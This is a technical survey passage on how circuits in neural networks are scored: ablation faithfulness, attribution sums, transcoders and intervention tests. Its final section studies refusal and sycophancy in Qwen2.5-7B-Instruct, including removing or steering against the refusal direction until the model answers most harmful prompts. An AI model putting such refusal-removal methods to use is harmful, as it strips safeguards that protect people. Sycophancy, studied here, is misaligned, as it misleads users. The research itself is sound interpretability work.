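Even at the edge level, ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit operates by replacing some of its components' inputs with activations from another sentence, average activations or zeros. A head may attend to the right token only because a component outside the circuit has marked it. If ablation removes that mark, the head may attend elsewhere. Geng and colleagues call this change context distortion.

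They asked whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. Their 14 tasks include four that earlier researchers had studied in pretrained models, among them the task with the names, and ten in small models built to contain a known circuit. For each circuit they computed two numbers, always under ablation:

- F, the faithfulness score, measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 100 prompts.
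- Q, the yardstick, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that agree with the full model's answers. For one task it is instead the share of valid answers.

Q always uses resampled values, whereas F may use resampled values, means or zeros. A misranking is a pair of circuits of the same size in which one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

To see whether this happens without any search method, Geng and colleagues altered the existing circuits by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of them. Under resampling, F misranked some pairs of altered circuits in every task, at rates of 4.4% to 7.8% in the pretrained models and 0.7% to 16.3% in the others. Under zero ablation, F sometimes did far worse. In one constructed model, it misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between an altered circuit and the known correct one, and the circuit it ranked higher had a Q 61 points lower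 on average.

They then compared circuits from four search methods. EAP ranks edges by a gradient estimate, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients for that estimate. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table shows how often F ranked the circuit with the lower Q as better on the four tasks in pretrained models. The last column gives the average difference in Q for the pairs misranked under resampling.

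| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Leaving ties aside, a score with no relation to Q would misrank about half of the pairs. Using another metric for F reduced the misranking only slightly. Under resampling, the original metric misranked 18.0% of the pairs, the difference in probability 17.6%, and the logit difference 16.4%.

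The losses under resampling are small. The 100 prompts, each with three corrupted inputs, give 300 answers, so a loss of one to two points is about three to six answers. Noise in Q may therefore explain some of these misrankings. It is unlikely to explain all of them, since 333 of the 2,879 misrankings among altered circuits in the pretrained models involved a loss of at least five points.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the search results, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points and a misranking by F on both sets of prompts. They then chose components at random and restored the clean values on those components' input edges outside the circuits. For each pair they tried up to 50 selections, covering 5% to 80% of the eligible components. A pair counted as repaired if a selection that corrected the ranking on the first set of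 prompts also corrected it on the second.

This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the components was enough, typically the inputs to one component, over 17 edges. So a small change in context can determine which circuit looks better.

The figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, because one success in up to 50 attempts was enough. Many of the pairs were also close, with an average loss of 3.4 points, so almost any disturbance might have reversed some of them. A useful comparison would be how often the same restorations reverse correct rankings.

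### What carries over to a feature

Q is also an ablation score, measured on the model's output. In half of the 100 selected cases, F also used resampling, and the misranking persisted when F and Q used the same prompts. The two scores then differed only in that one compared whole probability distributions and the other compared single answers, and context distortion affected both. The restoration experiment shows that which circuit F ranks higher depends on the context, but it doesn't show that the circuit with the higher Q is closer to what the model normally does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

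When F was computed with mean or zero ablation, part of the disagreement must come from comparing different types of ablation. The high disagreement rates in those columns show that the types often give different circuits the better score, but they don't show which is right.

Context distortion should affect features too, because it happens inside the circuit, whatever the target is. A feature's causes can behave abnormally when some of their inputs come from another sentence. The distortion may be milder for features in early layers, because it has fewer steps over which to grow.

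The rates from 13.2% to 24.4% don't carry over to features, since they come from comparing output probabilities with answers. But a similar problem arises at a feature's threshold, because a circuit that never makes the feature fire can recover more of the pre-activation on average than one that sometimes does. In the earlier example, the pre-activations are 4 and −1 and the threshold is 1. A circuit that brings the pre-activation to 0.9 on every input recovers 38% but never makes the feature fire. A circuit that brings it to 1.5 on half the inputs and leaves it at −1 on the rest recovers only 25% on average, but makes the feature fire half the time.

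For the same reason, a small difference in score between two feature circuits is weak evidence that one is better, especially if their ranking changes with the type of ablation. It also helps to check whether each circuit's components keep their clean-run values when everything else is corrupted. If a circuit restores the feature while its own components are far from those values, it is probably producing the activation differently from the full model.

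We can't tell from abnormal component values whether the circuit lacks a real cause or only the background conditions it needs. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent these conditions explicitly. Restoring clean values on a few edges outside the circuit can help find them, but even one restored edge could supply most of the feature's activation directly. To check for this, one can restore the same edges while the circuit's own edges carry corrupted values. If the feature still activates, the restored edges are supplying the activation themselves.

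## How circuits found with activation gradients are checked

Computing an ablation score takes extra runs of the model, and the score depends on the values that replace the ablated ones. In some circuits, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its activation, so a simpler check is to measure how much of the activation comes from the contributions that the circuit keeps. This check uses only values from the graph, so researchers also intervene on the original model to see whether its features respond as the graph predicts.

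### When contributions add up

Contributions estimated with ordinary gradients usually don't add up to the target. Suppose f = xy, with x = 2 and y = 3. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for x and 6 for y, which total 12, but f is only 6. An attention head performs this kind of multiplication when it weights the information it copies. If we treat x as the weight and hold it fixed, y's contribution is 6 and the total is correct, but x's contribution is counted as zero.

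In a graph built from transcoders with frozen attention, the contributions sum to the target's value, whether the target is a feature or a logit. This property comes from the graph, since contributions to a feature do not sum this way when one takes the gradient through the unmodified model.

Ge and colleagues state the property as a theorem. Call a node a leaf if no other node feeds into it, as with embeddings and error nodes. Write a_v for the value of node v and t for the target. Then

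a_t = sum over all leaves v of a_v · ∂a_t/∂a_v

The paper's definition of the attribution score prints this derivative upside down, but its algorithm uses the correct one.

The proof is short. A ReLU passes positive values through unchanged, so the activation of any active feature u is

a_u = sum over its inputs v of k(v, u) · a_v

where k(v, u) is the weight of the edge from v to u. Write this out for the target, replace every non-leaf a_v on the right with its own sum, and repeat until only leaves remain. The coefficient of each leaf is now the product of the weights along a path to the target, added up over all such paths. That is ∂a_t/∂a_v.

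This version leaves out biases, the constants added to each feature's input before the ReLU. Ge and colleagues removed the constants from their decoders but kept those in the encoders. If each feature u has a bias b_u, the sum needs an extra term b_u · ∂a_t/∂a_u for every active feature, including b_t for the target. One can treat the biases as additional leaves.

Biases also affect the percentages. If the target's bias is −2 and its inputs contribute a total of 6, its activation is 4. An input that contributes 3 then supplies 75% of the activation but only 50% of the inputs' total contribution. A negative bias might also explain why the opening-bracket feature supplied slightly more than 100% of the bracket feature's activation at "1" and "2".

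In a simple example without biases, three leaves contribute +5, +3 and −4 to a feature, so its activation is 4. The table shows what happens when a circuit keeps only some of these leaves. The last column applies the feature's ReLU to the sum.

| Contributions kept | Sum | Share of the original activation | Recomputed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +3, −4 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| +5, +3 | 8 | 200% | 8 |
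| +5, −4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| +3, −4 | −1 | −25% | 0 |

The 200% share means the circuit lacks a suppressor. Hierarchical attribution as published discards negative scores, so it would return this circuit at any threshold below 3. The last circuit has a sum of −1, but a ReLU feature can't have a negative activation, so running the circuit gives 0.

A share of 100% can also be misleading, because leaving out contributions of +20 and −20 doesn't change a circuit's sum. Reporting the omitted positive and negative contributions, as well as the total, therefore helps.

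### When pruning changes which features are active

Ge and colleagues state the theorem for any subgraph, but their proof assumes that every feature in the subgraph stays active. Pruning can break this assumption by turning off a feature between the leaves and the target. Suppose an intermediate feature receives +2 from one leaf and −1 from another, so its activation is 1. Its edge to the target has a weight of 3, and a third leaf contributes 5 to the target directly. The target's activation is then 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.

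If pruning removes the leaf that supplied +2, the remaining leaves' contributions, 5 and −3, sum to 2. But the intermediate feature now receives −1, so its ReLU outputs 0 and the target's activation is 5. The sum underestimates the target's activation even though the target is still active. Recomputing the circuit from its leaves upwards, with every ReLU applied, gives the correct activation.

Pruning a suppressor can also switch on a feature that was inactive in the original run. The graph contains only features that were active in that run, so neither the sum nor a recomputation within the graph would include it. Finding it requires rerunning the transcoders on the changed states.

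As long as no feature switches on or off and we count the biases separately, the sum equals what the circuit would contribute with everything outside it set to zero and the attention patterns frozen. It is therefore similar to upstream faithfulness with zero ablation, but it can differ a lot from a score based on a corrupted run. Suppose one leaf contributes 3 on both the clean and corrupted inputs, and another contributes 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A circuit with only the first leaf supplies 75% of the clean activation but recovers none of the difference between the two runs.

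Ge and colleagues point out that computing the sum requires no intervention, so backup components can't respond and distort it. For the same reason, the sum can't show what the model would do without the circuit.

The only figures Ge and colleagues give for the share a whole circuit recovers are for logits, and come from their comparison of hierarchical attribution with the usual method. That comparison may favour hierarchical attribution. They present the theorem as their way of evaluating circuits, and if they used it here, the score counted only routes that lie entirely inside the circuit. Hierarchical attribution selects nodes using those same routes, while the usual method selects nodes partly for routes that pruning then removes. Scoring both methods' circuits by ablation in the original model would be a fairer test.

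### How a transcoder can use a different mechanism

The theorem holds even for a poor transcoder. Ge and colleagues' transcoders explained 94% of the variance in the MLP's output in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, but only about 73% in layers 4 to 7. If the graph includes the error nodes, the contributions still add up, because those nodes account for whatever the transcoders miss.

When Ameisen and colleagues include error nodes and freeze attention, their model with transcoders reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on the input being studied. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for their smaller model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

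The two models can match exactly on one input and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of a transcoder that reproduces a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, with one unit for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units.

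Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new unit that fired on this input and produced all three 1s. The units for the three separate numbers stopped firing on it. Training produced this solution because one active unit incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The original layer has no such unit and processes the repeated input like any other.

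The sum would not reveal the problem. Suppose the new unit's activation is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On the repeated input this is 3 − 2 = 1, so the contributions and the bias add up exactly, and the transcoder's output is also correct. But a graph would show all three inputs as causes of the first output, when only the first input affects it in the real layer.

When x₃ drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first output stays at 1, but the transcoder unit's activation falls to 0.9. If no other unit fires, all three of the transcoder's outputs fall too.

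This is visible only in measurements taken after the layer. The unit's activation is defined by its three inputs, so it falls to 0.9 as the graph predicts, but the layer's output, or a later feature that depends on it, won't change as predicted. If the target feature is itself such a unit, its circuit can correctly explain when it fires even though the unit doesn't correspond to any step in the original model's computation.

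Olah suggests training transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated input, each transcoder output depends on three inputs instead of one, as in the real layer. Penalising this difference removed the memorised unit, but the ordinary units for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

It is unclear how far this applies to real models. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's state one layer at a time. Matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable, because neurons that represent several features add small entries to it that are unrelated to the feature being studied.

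### Testing predictions in the original model

To test a graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues change the model's state in the direction of one feature. They then compare the resulting changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. They found that the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) cites a mean Spearman correlation of 0.72 from a related test by Ameisen and colleagues. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here the predicted and actual effects of features on one another. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

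Mazur and colleagues ran their own test on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text by removing noise in four steps. They studied the part of the model that processes the image and the prompt in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They trained transcoders on the first 16 layers of both streams and evaluated graphs for 86 target features. Each graph explains one feature's pre-activation at one position and one denoising step.

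For each graph, they chose the 30 features with the most influence on the graph's other features. They removed each one in turn from the original model by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP's output. They then recorded how much the pre-activations of the other 29 features changed, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. They compared the size of each change with the total strength of the paths between the two features in the graph.

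The removal was done in the original model because a graph's predictions would match the transcoder version's behavior by construction. In the original model, the real MLPs respond to the removal and the attention patterns can change.

They also checked the sums of the contributions. If every contribution were included, the error would be zero apart from rounding, but they dropped contributions smaller than 0.001 to keep the graphs manageable, and pruning removed more. The table compares the two kinds of check. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the effects follow a straight line and depends mostly on the largest effects.

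| Measure | Image features (51) | Text features (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the sum, before pruning | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Median error in the sum, after pruning | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Average share supplied by features, after pruning | 46% | 84% |
| Average share supplied by error nodes, after pruning | 30% | 3.5% |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

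The graphs for text features did worse at ranking the effects of removals, even though they did better on every measure based on the sum. Their contributions were more complete, and far more of the total came from features instead of errors. A graph's sum is therefore not a good guide to how well the graph predicts interventions.

Mazur and colleagues attribute the lower ranking scores to weak and moderate effects. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The strongest effects matched the predictions better, which kept the Pearson correlations close. Spearman correlations also varied a lot between graphs, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features and from 0.32 to 0.73 for text features.

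Results from two other image generators show that the percentage error in a sum can be misleading. On FLUX.1[dev], the median error before pruning was 20.3%, about three times the figure for image features in the first model. The missing amount was slightly smaller, with a median of 2.55 instead of 3.10, but the total to be explained was much smaller, with a median of 11.8 instead of 50.5. The median Spearman correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.64 instead of 0.69. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the median error was 42.6% and the correlation was 0.57.

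### What the removals leave untested

The target can't be one of the 30 features in Mazur and colleagues' test, because they chose features by their influence on others in the graph and the target has no outgoing edges. The correlations therefore measure how well the graph predicts effects among the intermediate features, not how much the target falls when those features are missing.

The test also doesn't check whether an effect is positive or negative, so a prediction can count as accurate even if the graph shows one feature activating another that it actually suppresses. The predicted influence has no units, so a good correlation doesn't mean the graph predicts the size of an effect.

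Some mismatches may arise because the graph's influence measure ignores signs, so it counts routes in full even when they cancel in the model. Comparing each feature's signed attribution with the signed change in the target when that feature is removed would avoid this problem. The attribution has to include indirect routes, because removing a feature also affects the target through them.

The 86 targets came from case studies that the researchers chose after inspecting about 2,000 features and building roughly 150 graphs. They say the targets are not an independent sample. They did not select the pairs inside each graph by hand, but the results may still differ for features that nobody found interesting.

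Interventions can also test a single claim from a graph. Mazur and colleagues studied a feature for the colour red, which fires even when the prompt asks for a white stop sign. The graph showed that features for objects that are usually red helped activate it. On eight prompts with 30 images each, suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour 56.2% of the time. Also suppressing three of its sources in the graph raised this to 82.1%.

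As a control, they replaced these sources with three features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature. The control features gave the requested colour 76.7% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with the original sources. The features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7% for the control.

These results provide little evidence about upstream faithfulness, because an annotator judged the final image and the researchers suppressed the red feature itself in every condition. They also multiplied the activations by −80, far outside the range where the graph's linear description applies. Measuring the red feature after removing only its sources would test more directly whether those sources activate it.

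Another case included a control for the graph's ranking. A layer 12 feature for reflections had one dominant source in layer 11, and suppressing that source weakened or removed reflections. When the researchers instead suppressed two other layer 11 features, with only about 1% of the dominant source's attribution, all 85 images stayed the same. This helps rule out the possibility that any strong intervention would affect reflections.

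### A score for effects inside the circuit

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use a score they call causality, which summarises how strongly the features in a circuit depend on one another. They added it because the usual faithfulness and completeness scores reflect only the model's final performance.

The circuits explain the logit of an image's class in ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, three transformers that process an image as a grid of patches. Each circuit is made of autoencoder features, chosen by taking the k most important in the last layer and then the k most important in each earlier layer.

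Causality is computed by setting the circuit's features in one layer to their median values, measuring the fraction by which the activations of the circuit's features in later layers fall, and averaging this fraction over layers and features. It is therefore a form of completeness whose targets are the circuit's own later features.

The table shows their results for circuits of autoencoder features on 1,500 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the scores for ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, rounded to whole numbers. Each score is the average performance over a range of circuit sizes, with values below 0% or above 100% capped at those limits.

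| Circuit | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30 / 28 / 27 | 78 / 90 / 84 | 36 / 34 / 31 |
| Basic method | 65 / 59 / 51 | 94 / 99 / 99 | 47 / 42 / 40 |
| With edge-based selection | 74 / 64 / 52 | 93 / 99 / 99 | 49 / 43 / 43 |
| With corrected gradients too | 94 / 85 / 82 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 55 / 55 / 54 |

The basic method ranks a feature by its effect through all features in the next layer, while edge-based selection counts only effects through features already in the circuit. The gradient correction reduces noise in the backward pass. Combining edge-based selection with the gradient correction raised faithfulness by at least 26 percentage points but causality by at most 14.

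The best circuits had causality scores of 54% to 55%, so setting a circuit's features in an earlier layer to their medians removed, on average, just over half of the later features' activation. The rest may have come from features outside the circuit or from error nodes. A circuit can therefore reproduce almost all of the model's output while missing many of the causes of its own features' activation.

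Removing random features lowered the output measure almost as much as removing the selected ones, so completeness hardly distinguishes good circuits from bad ones in this experiment. Random circuits also had causality scores above 30%, perhaps partly because the average includes large circuits. The best circuits scored 19 to 23 points higher than random ones on causality, compared with 55 to 64 points higher on faithfulness.

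Causality is an average, so it can't show whether a circuit accounts for a particular feature. A score of 50% could mean that every later feature lost half of its activation, or that half of them lost all of it and the rest were unaffected. Causality also measures only the effect of removing the earlier features, so it doesn't show whether they could activate the later ones by themselves.

Kim and colleagues also traced circuits for individual features by replacing the class logit with a feature's activation. One feature in layer 3 detects the upper half of a curve. Its circuit starts with colour contrasts in layer 0, which combine into a line detector in layer 1 and a simpler curve detector in layer 2. Another circuit, for a feature that fires on the left side of objects, includes an error node. Kim and colleagues give no scores for either circuit, so the evidence is mainly that the steps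 make sense and, for the curve circuit, that it resembles circuits found earlier in another type of image model.

### Checks to report together

Researchers who explain a feature with a circuit should report how much of the feature's pre-activation comes from features, embeddings, error nodes and biases, and how much pruning removed. They should total positive and negative contributions separately. They should also report the activation recomputed with every ReLU applied, because the sum alone can be wrong for a pruned circuit.

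The report should also give upstream faithfulness and completeness, measured by ablation in the original model, and compare them with the scores of random circuits of the same size. Removing individual features shows whether the target changes in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount. These tests should include features several layers before the target, so that the original MLPs lie between the intervention and the measurement. They should also include some features that the graph ranks as unimportant.

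Disagreements between these checks can help to locate a problem. The table lists some common ones.

| Result | Possible reason | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is close to 100%, but upstream faithfulness is low | Ablation changed the attention patterns, or the transcoders use a different mechanism | Repeat the ablation with attention patterns and scaling factors held at their clean values |
| The sum is close to 100%, but the circuit recovers almost nothing relative to a corrupted run | The circuit's contributions are the same on both inputs | Compare each contribution between the two runs |
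| The sum is low, but upstream faithfulness is high | The ablation left error nodes or early layers intact | Score an empty circuit under the same conditions |
| The circuit is faithful, but removing single features has little effect | Several features can supply the same contribution | Remove them together |

If holding the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed restores upstream faithfulness, one probably has to explain separately where the heads attend or how the scaling changes. If the score stays low, the transcoders are the more likely cause. To check them, one can perturb the input to each MLP along the circuit and compare the change in the MLP's output with the change in its transcoder's output.

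## Both targets in one model: refusal and sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored circuits on both targets in one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters. They studied its refusal of harmful requests and its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, they asked what produces a certain internal quantity, how that quantity affects the output, and how much of the behaviour passes through it.

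The quantity is not the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. It is the projection of the residual stream onto a chosen direction,

z = v · h

where h is the state at one layer and token and v is a vector of length 1. They call z the coordinate. It has no threshold, so the distinction between activation and pre-activation disappears. It also needs no error nodes, because z is exactly the sum of what the embedding and each earlier block add along v.

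Each direction is the difference between the model's average states on two sets of text. For refusal, the sets are harmful and harmless prompts. For sycophancy, both sets contain the same questions, with an instruction to be sycophantic in one set and not to be in the other. The researchers built two sycophancy directions, one from the end of the prompt (at layer 15, like the refusal direction) and one from the average over the response (at layer 20). They used separate questions for building the directions, scoring edges, choosing circuit sizes and final testing. Most final tests use 64 questions.

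### Reconstruction, transmission and direct circuits

A reconstruction circuit ends at the coordinate, so its score measures upstream faithfulness. A transmission circuit starts at the direction's layer and ends at the logits. A direct circuit runs from the input to the logits, with no special role for the direction. The researchers ranked edges with integrated gradients and used the recovery formula for every circuit, but the runs and the measure differ between circuits.

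| Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, refusal | Harmful prompt | Same prompt, with the direction removed at every layer | Coordinate, summed over the prompt |
| Reconstruction, sycophancy | Sycophantic instruction | Same run, with the coordinate set to its value under the opposite instruction | Coordinate over the prompt or response |
| Transmission, both traits | Steered | Unsteered | Logit difference between the next tokens that the two runs favour |
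| Direct, refusal | Harmful prompt | Same prompt, with the direction removed at every layer | Refusal log-odds at the end of the prompt |
| Direct, sycophancy | Sycophantic instruction | Opposite instruction | Preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one |

The circuits also differ in how the researchers selected edges. A connected circuit keeps only edges that lie on complete paths from the source to the target. A top-ranked circuit keeps the edges with the highest scores, whether or not they connect.

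### Reconstructing the refusal coordinate

The researchers first checked that the refusal direction affects behaviour. The refusal log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model starts to refuse, averaged 4.943 on 64 harmful prompts, or about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the average to −4.064, or about 58 to 1 against. Removing it at every layer lowered the average to −12.642.

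A connected circuit with 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.268%) recovered 98.84% of the coordinate. Removing the circuit eliminated 93.90% of it.

These are very high scores for such a small circuit, but both runs process the same harmful prompt. The circuit shows how the layers rebuild the coordinate after an intervention deletes it. It may leave out the steps by which the model recognised the request as harmful, since those steps could be much the same in both runs. An earlier project, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for such steps by taking the gradient of the refusal direction with respect to early activations. It found interpretable features that matched the prompt's content.

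### Restoring the coordinate after ablation

Ablating an upstream circuit and then restoring only the coordinate shows how much of the circuit's effect on the output passes through that coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this with the 3,000 top-ranked edges, a different set from the connected circuit of 699.

Ablating these edges lowered the refusal log-odds from 4.943 to −9.734, while ablating random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then restored the coordinate's clean value at every prompt token, which raised the log-odds to 4.099 and recovered 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

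Restoring the complete state at layer 15 brought the log-odds back to exactly 4.943. This confirms that the code works but provides no information about refusal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the state at every position of a layer reproduces the full effect of the run it comes from, because later layers receive nothing else that differs.

Removing the coordinate at layer 15 from an otherwise clean run lowered the log-odds by 9.0, only 61% of the 14.7 lost by ablating the edges, so the 94.2% is not the coordinate's share of refusal. The two percentages would agree if the coordinate and the rest of the state had separate, additive effects. Damage to the rest of the state may matter little while the coordinate is intact but a lot once it is gone. Or the ablation may have pushed the coordinate below zero, whereas removal sets it to zero.

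The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the ablation inserted values from a run where the only direct change was removing this direction. Using edge values from a harmless prompt would also change other parts of the state, so restoring the coordinate might recover less.

The same 3,000 edges clearly affected refusal when the model wrote its own responses. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts. It refused 95.3% when only these edges kept their clean values, and 20.3% when these edges were ablated.

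### From the refusal direction to the response

To study transmission, the researchers steered the model against refusal and looked for the later edges that carry the effect, using Cheng and colleagues' method of comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same text. A connected circuit with 8,000 of the 194,117 edges (4.12%) recovered 87.05% of the effect, and removing that circuit eliminated 99.69% of it.

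| Condition | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.44% |
| Full steering | 3.13% |
| Steering through the circuit only | 9.38% |
| Steering through a random circuit only | 98.44% |
| Full steering with the circuit ablated | 98.44% |
| Full steering with a random circuit ablated | 7.81% |

The circuit preserved 93.4% of the change in behaviour, and steering had no effect without it. The researchers found the circuit using only prompts on which steering had succeeded, but tested it on 64 other prompts.

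This doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit when it refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues found that vectors from three different methods, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, relied on circuits that overlapped by about 90% or more. If such different vectors act through nearly the same later edges, finding those edges can't show which direction the model normally uses.

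Steering can also push the state much further than any natural input would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering for tense conversion in a Qwen model and for translation in a Llama model. The vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the state. Neither steering at the natural size nor copying in the natural state at that one layer had much effect. These tasks are unlike refusal, but the results show that a vector can control the output without recreating the state that normally produces it.

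### Two stages or one

A two-stage circuit joins a reconstruction circuit to a circuit for the later layers. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu combined the reconstruction circuit's 699 edges with up to 10,000 later edges, which they selected separately from the 8,000 used for steering. They compared the result with top-ranked direct circuits of the same size, using the same corrupted run and the same target, the refusal log-odds, for both kinds of circuit.

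| Total edges | Output faithfulness, two-stage | Output faithfulness, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.49% | 54.85% |
| 8,199 | 84.45% | 73.63% |
| 8,699 | 84.87% | 74.39% |
| 10,699 | 85.61% | 71.10% |

The difference was larger in free generation, where the model writes its own response. The model refused 98.44% of the prompts normally and 31.25% after the direction was removed. It refused 90.63% with only the 10,699-edge two-stage circuit intact, and 51.56% with only the direct circuit of the same size. The two circuits therefore preserved 88.37% and 30.23%, respectively, of the gap between the normal refusal rate and the rate after removal.

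The direct circuits in the table didn't have to be connected. The smallest connected direct circuit with comparable faithfulness had 21,605 edges, about twice as many as the two-stage circuit, and recovered 86.50%. In a test on 16 prompts, it kept refusal at 75%, compared with 100% normally and 0% with the direction removed.

Searching for the causes of the coordinate therefore helped find a circuit that also explains the output. But part of the saving may come from how edges are counted. A direct circuit needs a separate edge from every early component to each later component that reads it, while in the two-stage circuit a later component can read the whole state at layer 15 through one edge. The researchers warn against comparing edge counts between graphs with different boundaries.

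The two-stage circuit also passes on the complete layer 15 state that its first half produces, not just the coordinate. Its success shows that layer 15 is a convenient place to divide this computation, but it isn't evidence that everything relevant passes through that coordinate. The corruption removes the refusal direction, so the comparison favours a method that specifically targets that direction. Replacing the harmful prompt with a harmless one would be a fairer test.

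### Sycophancy is easy to steer but hard to trace back

For sycophancy, a language model scored each response from 0 to 100. Steering along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions on 300 questions, and steering along the response direction closed 21.0%. Using both closed 74.9%.

A connected circuit with 2,998 of 70,157 edges (4.27%), about as compact as the one for refusal, recovered 91.63% of the effect of steering along the response direction. Full steering lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4. With the circuit removed, steering left the score at 80.0.

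Reconstruction gave a different picture. The table shows circuits for both coordinates, with upstream faithfulness and the share of the coordinate lost on removal.

| Coordinate | Type of circuit | Edges | Upstream faithfulness | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Top-ranked | 3,000 | 103.0% | 87.3% |
| Prompt | Connected | 3,403 | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Prompt | Connected | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
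| Response | Top-ranked | 3,000 | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Response | Connected | 7,326 | 72.1% | 68.3% |
| Response | Connected | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |

The connected circuit for the prompt coordinate needed 16,451 edges to pass the 85% threshold, about 24 times the refusal circuit's 699. No connected circuit for the response coordinate passed the threshold. The two smaller connected circuits had modest effects on judged sycophancy, but the researchers tested those effects on just eight questions.

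Some of the difference between the traits could come from how the runs were corrupted. For refusal, the researchers deleted the direction at every layer, while for sycophancy they replaced the coordinate with its value under the opposite instruction. Trying both corruptions on both traits would separate the effect of the trait from that of the corruption.

### High scores without a path from the input

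The top-ranked circuits nearly match the full coordinate but don't contain complete paths from the input. They include edges that end at the coordinate itself, and these edges can supply its value without showing where that value came from.

Suppose an early component D detects the instruction to be sycophantic and has the value 1. A later component W adds 4D to the coordinate. The corruption sets the coordinate to 0 but doesn't change D. A circuit that contains only the edge from W to the coordinate then scores 100%, because W still receives the value 1 from D through an edge outside the circuit. If the corrupted run instead used the opposite instruction, D would be 0 there, so W would receive 0 and the same circuit would score 0%.

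Hanna and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the input and discarding every component that has no incoming edges in the circuit. Such a component receives only corrupted values, so keeping it has the same effect as leaving it out. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, their simplest gradient method gave high scores to many such components. When they selected 100 or 200 edges, pruning removed all of them.

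Without these precautions, a high score shows which components write to the coordinate but not why. Requiring connected paths helps but isn't enough. If the corruption leaves D unchanged, a search can connect W to the input through another component whose value happens to change, and the circuit will still omit the real cause. This applies to the 699-edge refusal circuit too. Explaining the origin of a coordinate requires both a complete path and a corrupted input that changes the values of the suspected causes.

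### Changing the instruction instead of the coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu repeated the sycophancy search with the sycophantic instruction in the clean run and the opposite instruction in the corrupted run, without intervening on the coordinate.

Ablating the 50 top-ranked edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.19 to 45.87, while ablating a random set of the same size lowered it only to 72.02. But the top-ranked edges recovered only 8.7% of the response coordinate's change. They strongly affect the output but explain very little of the coordinate, so the two scores disagree in a real model.

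Connected circuits were very large. One from the input to the coordinate recovered only 82.89% even with 200,000 edges. The table shows two direct circuits from the instruction to the output. Output faithfulness here is based on the preference between stored answers, while the last two columns give the judged sycophancy of the model's own responses.

| Edges | Output faithfulness | Normal score | Score with only the circuit intact | Score with the circuit ablated |
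|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,776 | 16.9% | 81.95 | 27.38 | 20.35 |
| 99,979 | 76.8% | 80.53 | 75.07 | 20.46 |

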